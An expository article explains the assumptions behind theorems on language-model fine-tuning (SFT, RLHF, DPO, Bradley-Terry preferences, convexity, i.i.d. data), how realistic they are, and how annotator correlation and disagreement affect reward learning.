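# Simplifying assumptions in the theory of neural network fine-tuning, and how realistic they are

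## Fine-tuning objectives and what an assumption does in a proof

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained neural network on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Companies that build chat assistants start with a network that has learned to continue text of almost any kind, and fine-tune it until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Most alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, is fine-tuning.

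Researchers have proved many theorems about fine-tuning. Some give conditions under which training on human comparisons recovers the behaviour people prefer. Others bound how fast the training error falls, or show that two models debating in front of a judge do best by being honest. All of them start from assumptions that make the mathematics tractable, and hardly any of these assumptions are literally true of a training run at a company. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a "significant gap" between typical training setups and the theoretical models of them, and calls for either reasonable assurance that the gap is harmless or a theory that closes it.

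Such a gap can be acceptable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares the idealised settings of learning theory to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which everyone knows is a simplification but which still gives intuition about the real world. But someone who wants to use a theorem to help decide whether a model is safe needs more than intuition, and so has to know what each assumption does in the proof.

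### Weights, loss and policy

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, which one can write together as a single vector $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with those weights. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent takes a small step downhill, then computes the slopes again and repeats:

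$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. This conditional distribution over responses is called the model's policy. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

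### Three objectives

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest. Someone collects $N$ prompts with good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A response with probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9. The gradient for a single example is $-\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$. Because of the division by $\pi_\theta$, a demonstration that the model would almost never have produced can change the weights a lot.

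Good demonstrations are costly, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. To learn from such judgements one needs a model of how people make them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

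where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin toss; a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note, adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes no preference, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of the reward.

This is quite a strong claim about people. It reduces everything that makes a response good to one number. It also rules out circular preferences, so if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C.

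Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that scores responses, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which annotators preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

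The left-hand term is the expected reward. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi_\theta$, and it is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the new policy gives zero probability to responses that had three quarters of the probability under the reference policy, and keeps the rest in their old proportions. The divergence is then $\log 4\approx 1.39$. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is about 0.14, so the expected reward must rise by at least that much to offset it. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

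The expectation is over responses $y\sim\pi_\theta$ sampled from the model being trained. Unlike with the supervised loss, every change to the weights therefore also changes the data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, whose best policy has a known formula, and turned that formula round so that the policy itself expresses the reward. What remains is a loss on the comparisons. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability. The loss is then

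$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. If the policy then doubles the probability of a preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket with $\beta=0.1$ becomes 0.139 and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can also fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, if the rejected one's probability falls faster. In the gradient, each pair's weight grows with how wrongly the current policy ranks it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

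### The log-linear policy

Many theorems about these objectives concern something much simpler than a large language model, the log-linear policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y')\big)}$$

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response. Training changes only the weights $\theta$, which determine how much each feature counts towards a score. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities.

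The attraction is easy to see. In a deep network the weights of one layer alter what the next layer receives, and the loss depends on all of them through a long chain of products and non-linear functions. In a log-linear policy each score is a plain weighted sum. The supervised loss becomes convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. The gain for DPO is larger still, because two responses to the same prompt share a denominator, and it cancels:

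$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\theta\cdot\big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO is then logistic regression on differences of features, a problem that statisticians have understood for decades.

Fernando and colleagues remark that the log-linear form fully describes a language model when training changes only the output projection, the last weight matrix, which converts the network's internal representation into scores for the next token. Everything below that matrix stays frozen and supplies the features. Strictly, this is true only for one token at a time. The probability of a 500-token response is a product of 500 softmax probabilities, each with its own denominator, and these denominators do not cancel in DPO because they differ between responses. Developers also seldom train the last matrix alone. For full fine-tuning, or for low-rank adaptation (LoRA, in which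 each weight change is a product of two thin matrices), Fernando and colleagues say only that they believe the log-linear form still offers insight, and they turn to experiments.

Fernando and colleagues study a developer who runs $T$ steps of DPO and then $T$ steps of supervised fine-tuning. They assume a log-linear policy whose features have bounded length, and construct datasets on which the final model falls short of the best compromise between the two losses by a fixed amount, however large $T$ becomes. The log-linear assumption makes the proof feasible. The proof has to follow the weights through two non-linear losses in succession, which can be done for a weighted sum of features but is far out of reach for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They also trained Llama-3-8B and Pythia-1B and found forgetting there too, with the DPO loss rising during the supervised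 stage. These experiments are decent evidence that forgetting occurs in real networks, but no evidence that the features stay frozen, as the log-linear policy assumes.

### From assumption to inequality to conclusion

Most theorems about convergence (whether and how fast training approaches a low loss) have the same structure. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) describes it as a chain of two inequalities. The quantity of interest is at most some algebraic expression, and that expression is at most some bound that shrinks as training goes on. The assumptions justify these two inequalities.

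Take the classic case. Let $F$ be the loss and $\theta^*$ the weights at which it is lowest. Assume that $F$ is convex, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. Applied to the tangent at the current weights $\theta_t$, this gives

$$F(\theta_t)-F(\theta^*)\;\le\;\nabla F(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$$

On the left is the distance still to fall. On the right is something one can control, because gradient descent steps along $\nabla F(\theta_t)$. The update rule implies

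$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2=\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,\nabla F(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)+\eta^2\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2$$

Add this up over $T$ steps. The squared distances cancel in pairs, apart from the initial and final ones. If training starts at distance $D$ from $\theta^*$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, the sum of the products $\nabla F(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ is at most $D^2/2\eta+\eta TG^2/2$, and the choice $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$ makes that $DG\sqrt T$. Divide by $T$ and put the convexity inequality back in:

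$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F(\theta_t)-F(\theta^*)\big)\le\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}$$

Four times as many steps halve the bound.

The proof uses convexity only once, in the opening inequality. The rest is algebra on the update rule and holds for any loss with bounded gradients. If random batches replace the full gradient, each batch must also give the full gradient on average, and the proof assumes independent sampling from a fixed dataset to ensure this. The distance $D$ is a factor in the final bound.

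So the conclusion depends on the inequality, and convexity is only one way of getting it. A non-convex loss can also satisfy it. Consider a single weight $w$ and the loss $F(w)=w^2/(1+w^2)$, which has its minimum at $w=0$ and flattens out on either side. This loss stops being convex once $|w|$ exceeds about 0.58. But the right-hand side of the inequality divided by the left is $2/(1+w^2)$, which is at least 1 for every $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the inequality still holds when $|w|$ is between 0.58 and 1.

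Further out, the inequality holds in a weaker form. At $w=3$ the ratio is 0.2, so the distance left to fall is at most five times the right-hand side. A run that starts there and never moves further out has the same guarantee, but with a bound five times larger. In general, if the ratio stays above some positive $K$, the bound is multiplied by $1/K$. Real networks are less regular than this valley. Tran and colleagues found that the inequality held in weakened form in some small non-convex training runs and failed entirely in others.

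It is therefore a fallacy, called denying the antecedent, to infer "the theorem's conclusion is false" from "the loss is not convex". Even if the inequality failed, the conclusion could still be true, since a different proof might establish it, and people have successfully trained networks of the kinds for which Tran and colleagues saw the inequality fail.

If a model violates a theorem's assumption, the theorem gives no reason to believe its conclusion about that model. Anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion has to measure the inequality directly, find a proof from weaker premises, or test the conclusion by experiment. This also applies to theorems with discouraging conclusions. Fernando and colleagues proved their forgetting result for log-linear policies, so it does not by itself show that a developer who trains every layer will have the same problem.

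### The assumptions, sorted by subject

The assumptions in this literature fall under five subjects. The row on distance travelled concerns a limit that Simon and colleagues call lazy learning, in which the weights barely move from their initial values.

| Subject | Typical assumption | A result that rests on it | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The comparisons form a fixed dataset of independent draws from the Bradley-Terry model | With enough comparisons, the DPO fit approaches the true preferences (Rafailov and colleagues) | Average loss on the sample stands in for expected loss |
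| Set of representable functions | Some setting of the weights gives exactly the best policy | DPO recovers the optimum of the RLHF objective (Rafailov and colleagues) | The best policy overall is also the best that the network can express |
| Shape of the loss | The loss is convex | The average loss gap of gradient descent shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ (Tran and colleagues) | The gap is at most gradient times displacement |
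| Distance travelled | The weights stay very close to their starting values | A network in the lazy limit trains like a linear model with fixed features (Simon and colleagues on lazy learning) | A first-order approximation replaces the network |
| End point | Training reaches an equilibrium or a local minimum | Safety guarantees for debate and similar oversight schemes (AISI) | The guarantee describes behaviour at the equilibrium only |

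One modelling choice can determine several rows at once. A log-linear policy, for example, limits which functions the model can represent and also fixes the shape of the loss.

### A typical run

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning in practice in unusual detail. A team at Amazon fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active for any one token. There were eight stages, each after the first starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of the stage before. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then coding, then instruction following. Next came three stages for agents that use tools, and then RLHF.

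The supervised stage made three passes over 9.01 million examples. It used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly. The learning rate rose for 100 steps to $5\times10^{-5}$ and then fell along a cosine curve towards a tenth of that. The training loss fell from 0.84 to about 0.42 during the first pass. It then dropped abruptly at the start of each further pass, to 0.38 and finally 0.34, as the examples repeated. Scores on held-out tests had already levelled off during the first pass, and the team was not trying to minimise the training loss, so they used the checkpoint from step 3,799 even though the loss was lower at the end of training, about 3,300 steps later.

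In the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues used a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. In each round the model wrote 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, automatic checkers marked them right or wrong, and the optimiser took two steps. The team kept only prompts on which the model succeeded sometimes but no more than 80% of the time, so the mix of prompts shifted as the model improved. They set the KL penalty's coefficient to zero, which removes one of the two terms in the textbook objective. The instruction-following stage ended when it reached its step limit, while the reward was still rising. For the final RLHF stage they used about 76,000 prompts and an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, subtracted a penalty for long answers, and released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

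Amazon's recipe has no DPO stage, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes one. Supervised fine-tuning there took two passes, and the weights of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model were a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates, a point that neither run need have reached. DPO took a single pass over 200,000 pairs, with a short warm-up and then a linear decline in the learning rate. The Ai2 team tuned the number of pairs because beyond some point more preference training made the model worse. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from a strong outside model and the rejected one from a much weaker outside model, so the pairs were not human comparisons of the model's own responses.

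Reinforcement learning followed, again with a constant learning rate and no KL penalty, even though some of the rewards came from another model's judgement of open-ended chat. The first release of the 32-billion-weight model had 750 steps of this training. Ai2 later extended the run to 2,300 steps and stopped for lack of computing power, before performance had reached its maximum.

Other recent accounts fit the pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, reports that strong open models use the same order, imitation and then reinforcement, and that the makers of DeepSeek-R1 went through both stages twice. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) both report two supervised passes and one pass of DPO, with linearly declining learning rates. Because both rely on Ai2's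 datasets, they partly copy one recipe and are weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. Developers of the largest closed models rarely publish their settings in this much detail, and their runs may differ.

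## Independent samples from a fixed dataset

Most theorems about learning from data assume that the examples are i.i.d., meaning drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Theorems about fine-tuning usually also assume that the dataset stays fixed while the weights change. A dataset can satisfy one of these assumptions and violate the others, and proofs use each one for a different purpose.

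Examples are independent if seeing some of them doesn't help someone who already knows the distribution guess the rest. Independence makes random errors tend to cancel in an average. Suppose a model's weights were fixed before anyone looked at the data, and its loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Then the average loss over $n$ independent examples is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$ of the expected loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that is 0.014. If the 10,000 examples were all copies of one example, the average would be no more accurate than a single draw.

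Identical distribution means that every example comes from the same source, ideally the source of the prompts the model will receive in use. When those sources match, the average loss over the examples converges to the expected loss in use. A developer who collects half the data from programmers and half from schoolchildren can estimate the loss on that mixture very accurately, but still be badly wrong about the loss in use if nine in ten users are schoolchildren.

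Fixedness means that the data do not depend on the weights. The training loss is then the same function of $\theta$ at step 1 and at step 1,000, and a batch drawn at random from the dataset gives its gradient on average. The convergence proof in the previous section needs such unbiased gradients. (In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training responses, so fixedness fails, which is the subject of the next section.)

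Unbiased gradients don't require independent examples, though. Suppose every example in a dataset has a near-copy somewhere else in it. If the developer draws each batch at random from the dataset, as optimisation theorems require, the batch gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the training loss. But the near-copies weaken the link between the training loss and the loss on new prompts. Theorems about generalisation, which describe that link, require the dataset itself to be a random draw from the world.

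### A bound for reward learning

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) contains a good example of the second kind, a theorem about reward models. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y)=\omega^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where the feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector $\omega^*$ has length at most $B$. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and so do the responses to each prompt. Annotators choose between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$. The developer fits weights $\hat\omega$ by minimising the usual loss on $n$ comparisons.

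Write $z_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. In the simplest case, where the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\omega-\omega^*)\cdot z_i\big)^2}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}$$

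The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two responses, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. On the right, $C$ is a fixed constant. (The printed lemma has $LB$, but its proof gives $2LB$.) The factor $1/\gamma$ is about 9.5 when $LB=1$ and about 57 when $LB=2$. It grows quickly because annotators nearly always choose the same response when the gap is large, so their choices provide little information about its exact size.

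The proof starts from the fact that the fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true weights. Near the true weights the loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$, so the fitted weights can be far away only if the gradient at the true weights is large. That gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i V_i z_i$, where $V_i$ is the noise in label $i$: 1 or 0, according to which response won, minus the Bradley-Terry probability of 1. The squared size of the gradient, measured in suitable units, is a double sum

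$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}V_iV_j$$

in which the matrix $M$ depends only on the features. This is where independence enters. If the labels are independent, the product $V_iV_j$ averages to zero whenever $i\ne j$, and only the $n$ diagonal terms remain. Zhu and colleagues show that their sum is at most $d/n$, and a standard inequality then gives a bound that holds with high probability. Without independence all $n^2$ terms can contribute. The properties of $M$ in the proof then guarantee only that the double sum is at most 1, which does not shrink however many comparisons the developer collects.

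The lemma requires less than i.i.d. data. It takes the compared prompts and responses as given, so a developer could pick them by hand or repeat them. The label noise must be independent and have mean zero, and its mean is zero only if a single $\omega^*$ generated every label.

For a reward model with 4,096 features, 33,000 comparisons and $LB=1$, the bound's right-hand side is about 3.4, ignoring $C$ and $\delta$. This is nearly worthless, because the assumptions already limit both the true and the predicted gap to the range from $-2$ to 2, so the error could never exceed 4. The theorem is useful for its rate, by which four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound covers only pairs like those that annotators compared, so it gives no guarantee about a policy that produces other kinds of responses (the problem of coverage). For reward models that are not linear in their weights,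 Zhu and colleagues could prove only a bound with an extra term that does not shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave its removal as an open problem.

### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

Real preference data violate independence because many comparisons come from the same ranking. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so nine responses give 36.

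Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, and a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. They point out that comparisons within a ranking are strongly correlated. Each response in a ranking of $K$ responses appears in $K-1$ comparisons, so when $K = 9$ a single pass can produce eight gradient updates on the same response. They then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element, which stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. This also took less compute, because the network had to process each response only once.

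Batching cures the repeated updates, but it adds no information. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information a clustered sample contains. If a cluster has $m$ observations and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is larger than for independent observations by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, the design effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 rankings of nine responses, so 36,000 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is $1+35\times0.3=11.5$, and the 36,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 3,130 independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the answer depends on it heavily:

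| Correlation within a ranking | Design effect | Independent comparisons worth the same as 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.75 | 13,090 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 8,000 |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 3,130 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 1,640 |

If comparisons from the same ranking have a correlation of 0.3, the 6 pairs in a ranking of four responses carry about as much information as 2.4 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine carry about as much as 3.1. Ranking nine responses instead of four therefore gives six times as many pairs but only about 30% more information.

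Assuming a single correlation for all pairs is itself a simplification. Some correlation exists even if annotators behave exactly as the theory assumes. If responses A, B and C are equally good and A beats B in a ranking, then A beats C with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, because a response that has just won is more likely to be one that this annotator happened to like. In this idealised model, pairs with no response in common are independent, so in a ranking of nine responses each pair is independent of 21 of the other 35. Real annotators add a worse correlation, because one who likes long answers will tend to favour the longer response in all 36 pairs, and again in the next ranking.

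That last effect also extends across different rankings by the same person. InstructGPT's reward data had 33,000 training prompts, or roughly 825 for each of its about 40 contractors if they shared the work equally. If rankings by the same person had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be 9.2, and the 33,000 rankings would be equivalent to about 3,570 independent ones. Adding annotators would help, but adding prompts would hardly help, because 40 people with that correlation can never supply the equivalent of more than 4,000 independent rankings.

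If the developer wants to match the preferences of those 40 people, they are the whole population, and choosing them introduces no sampling error. If the developer wants to match the preferences of users in general, the choice does matter, and there is some evidence of how much. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. That is a small loss, though the held-out labellers had passed the same screening test as the others.

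The team also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, accepted at most 200 from any one user, and put all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set. The last precaution matters most for interpreting the results, because having the same users in both sets inflates the test score.

### What bounds for dependent data cost

Concentration bounds, which limit how far an average strays from its expectation, also exist for dependent data, and Zhu and colleagues prove one for this case. They assume that annotators rank $K$ responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The annotator picks a favourite with softmax probabilities, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. The developer splits each ranking into pairs and fits the ordinary pairwise loss, as OpenAI did. The proof groups the noise terms by ranking and assumes independence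 only between groups, and the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

But $n$ now counts rankings rather than pairs. With nine responses per ranking, the bound implies that a developer who counted all 36 pairs as independent would claim an error six times too small. The design-effect calculation at a correlation of 0.3 gives a factor of 3.4, so the worst-case bound is more pessimistic than a moderate correlation warrants, because its proof assumes nothing about how pairs within a ranking depend on each other. Zhu and colleagues also show that, with enough data, fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it into pairs.

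The same trick allows for annotators' habits if we treat each annotator as a group. For InstructGPT, $n$ would then be 40, and with thousands of features the bound would be vacuous. Martingale bounds require only that each label's noise has mean zero given everything that came before, so a developer can choose the next prompt based on earlier answers while needing almost no extra samples. They don't cover an annotator whose labels are consistently biased in one direction. Mixing bounds allow neighbouring examples to depend on each other if the dependence fades with distance, and they replace $n$ with $n$ divided by the time the dependence takes to fade. They don't cover an annotator's taste for long answers, because the dependence it creates doesn't fade.

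So dependence usually reduces the effective sample size, and a developer who knows which examples are related can estimate by how much. All these bounds still require the noise to average to zero around a single true reward, and they don't protect against errors that someone introduces on purpose.

### Annotators who disagree

In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 data, pairs of training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and pairs from a separate group who had contributed no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The responses they labelled were much weaker than those of current models, so the rate today could be quite different.

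An agreement rate of this size is consistent with two very different situations. All annotators might share one reward and each pick the better response with probability 84%, in which case two of them agree about 73% of the time. Agreement would also be about 73% if 84% of annotators always preferred one kind of response and 16% always preferred the other. The Bradley-Terry model is right in the first situation, and more data will reveal the shared reward, but in the second there is no shared reward.

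Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in the second case. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or, sometimes, the instructions the annotator was following. They assume unlimited comparisons between uniformly random pairs of responses, a reward model that can give any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores. They prove that the reward model then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it beats the alternatives.

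The data here are i.i.d. if a company draws a random annotator for every comparison, because the labels are then independent and come from one unchanging distribution. But the theorem about reward models also assumes mean-zero noise, and that assumption fails even with unlimited data, because no single reward gives the right probabilities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value grant information at 0 and essay tips at 1, while the other 20% value grant information at 10 and essay tips at 1. On average, the grant information is worth 2 and the tips 1. But 80% of comparisons favour the tips, so the reward model scores them higher by about $\log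 4\approx1.39$, and a policy trained on it will leave out the grant information.

The reward model can rank one response above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response B loses to A 60% of the time but always beats C, so on average it beats the alternatives 70% of the time, and the reward model puts it first. Without C in the pool, A would have come first. The learned order of A and B thus depends on which other responses the developer sampled. B may also have a lower average value than A. If the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, then A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 3.8.

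Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can recover the average in every case from comparisons alone. Comparisons show which response each person prefers, but not how much they care. In the grant example, if the 20% valued the grant information at 1.5 instead of 10, they would give the same labels, but its average value would fall to 0.3 and the tips would be the better choice.

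The learned order of responses matches their order by average value if each annotator's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each response. This condition holds for random slips of attention but not for differences in taste, income or political views, which shift an annotator's judgments of many responses in the same direction.

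Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models' inputs didn't include which criterion was used. The researchers then had each reward model score a safe and a harmful response to the same jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness half for 52.4%, and one trained on both halves for 25.1%.

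Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response and judge the response by the low end of that range. In one version, this cut the figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing how well the model recognised helpful answers. They tested the reward models on ready-made pairs and did not train a policy, and the two sets of instructions conflict more sharply than most annotators do. Theorems that assume i.i.d. data still hold in such a case, but they show the reward model converging to a quantity that nobody set out to learn.

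### Many values without conflict

Diversity causes much less trouble when people care about different things than when they disagree about the same thing. Im and Li (2024) analyse DPO in the first case in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*. They assume that there are $K$ values, such as risk aversion or openness, and that each value has one cluster of prompts with statements that fit it and another with statements that oppose it. In the network's internal representation, each cluster is a small Gaussian cloud, and the directions for different values are at right angles. All prompts in a cluster share one preferred and one rejected response, each a single token. The training set has $Q$ i.i.d. examples from every cluster, and training changes only the output matrix.

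In this setup, the influence of one training example on another is the product of two numbers. One measures whether the examples share their preferred and rejected tokens, and the other is the similarity of their internal representations. Examples about different values have little influence on each other, so Im and Li can track how every example's reward margin (the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss) grows. Unusually, they analyze the model after a finite training time instead of assuming that training converges. At that time, which is proportional to $K$, every training margin is positive but none has passed $\log 3$, and they show that the model ranks at most a fraction $2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$ of new examples wrongly.

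For ten values, this falls to about 5% once $Q$ passes 875, and for a hundred values, once it passes about 995. Having ten times as many values therefore requires only slightly more examples of each. Im and Li call this logarithmic growth a scaling law.

The numbers themselves deserve little trust, because the theorem holds only with probability at least

$$1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\big(c\sqrt Q/5,\;Q^{3/4}/256\big)\Big)$$

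where $c$ is an unspecified constant. With $K=10$ and $Q=875$ this expression is far below zero, so nothing follows. It becomes positive only when $Q$ reaches at least 160,000 or so. The clouds must also be extremely tight, with a spread in each direction of at most $1/(32\sqrt Q)$, or about 0.001 for 875 examples, when each value moves the centre of a cloud by 1.

The experiments are more persuasive about the general picture. In Llama-2-7B, statements about different personality traits had nearly perpendicular representations after Im and Li subtracted what they all shared. When they fine-tuned every layer with DPO on between 1 and 16 traits, the margins grew more slowly with more traits, on both training and test examples. But each statement about these traits had a right answer. If half the annotators had wanted a risk-averse model and half a bold one, this would have been a case of hidden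 context, and extra examples would not have helped.

### Several passes over the same data

Developers also use each example more than once. The typical runs in the previous section made two or three supervised passes over the data, and Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen.

Making several passes over the dataset doesn't violate the assumption in a theorem like the one on reward models. The theorem concerns the weights that minimise the loss on the dataset, however many passes the optimiser needed to find them. The proof also covers an optimiser that stops before reaching the minimum, by adding a term to the bound for the remaining loss. The $n$ in the bound counts distinct comparisons, so a second pass doesn't increase it.

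Optimisation proofs usually assume that each batch is drawn independently from the whole dataset, but in practice developers shuffle the data and go through it in order, so no example repeats until all the others have been used. Later batches in a pass then depend on earlier ones. Suppose four examples have gradients of 3, 1, $-1$ and $-3$, which average 0. If the first draw is 3, the remaining three average $-1$, so the next gradient is biased. But the four gradients in a complete pass always sum to 0, whereas four independent draws could all be 3. If the weights move little during a pass, the biases cancel. For smooth and strongly convex losses, mathematicians have proved that shuffling eventually converges faster than independent draws, so the false assumption is harmless there, and even conservative.

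Repeating examples can hurt generalisation. One way to bound this effect, which Im and Li mention as an alternative to their own method, is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model would change if one of the $n$ examples were different. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, no gradient has norm greater than $G$, and each step uses one randomly drawn example. Consider two training runs with learning rate $\eta$ on datasets that differ in a single example. Each step draws that example with probability $1/n$, and when it does, the distance between the two models grows by at most $2\eta G$. The other steps don't increase the distance, provided the learning rate is small enough. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\eta GT/n$, and the expected gap between test loss and training loss is at most $2\eta G^2T/n$. Since $T/n$ is the number of passes over the data,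 the bound grows in proportion to the number of passes and to the learning rate.

This argument still needs independent examples. If the swapped example is one of 36 comparisons from a ranking, the other 35 contain much of the same information, so swapping it reveals little about what happens on a new prompt. One has to swap the entire ranking, so $n$ again counts rankings. The argument also needs convexity, which a deep network doesn't guarantee, to keep the runs from drifting apart.

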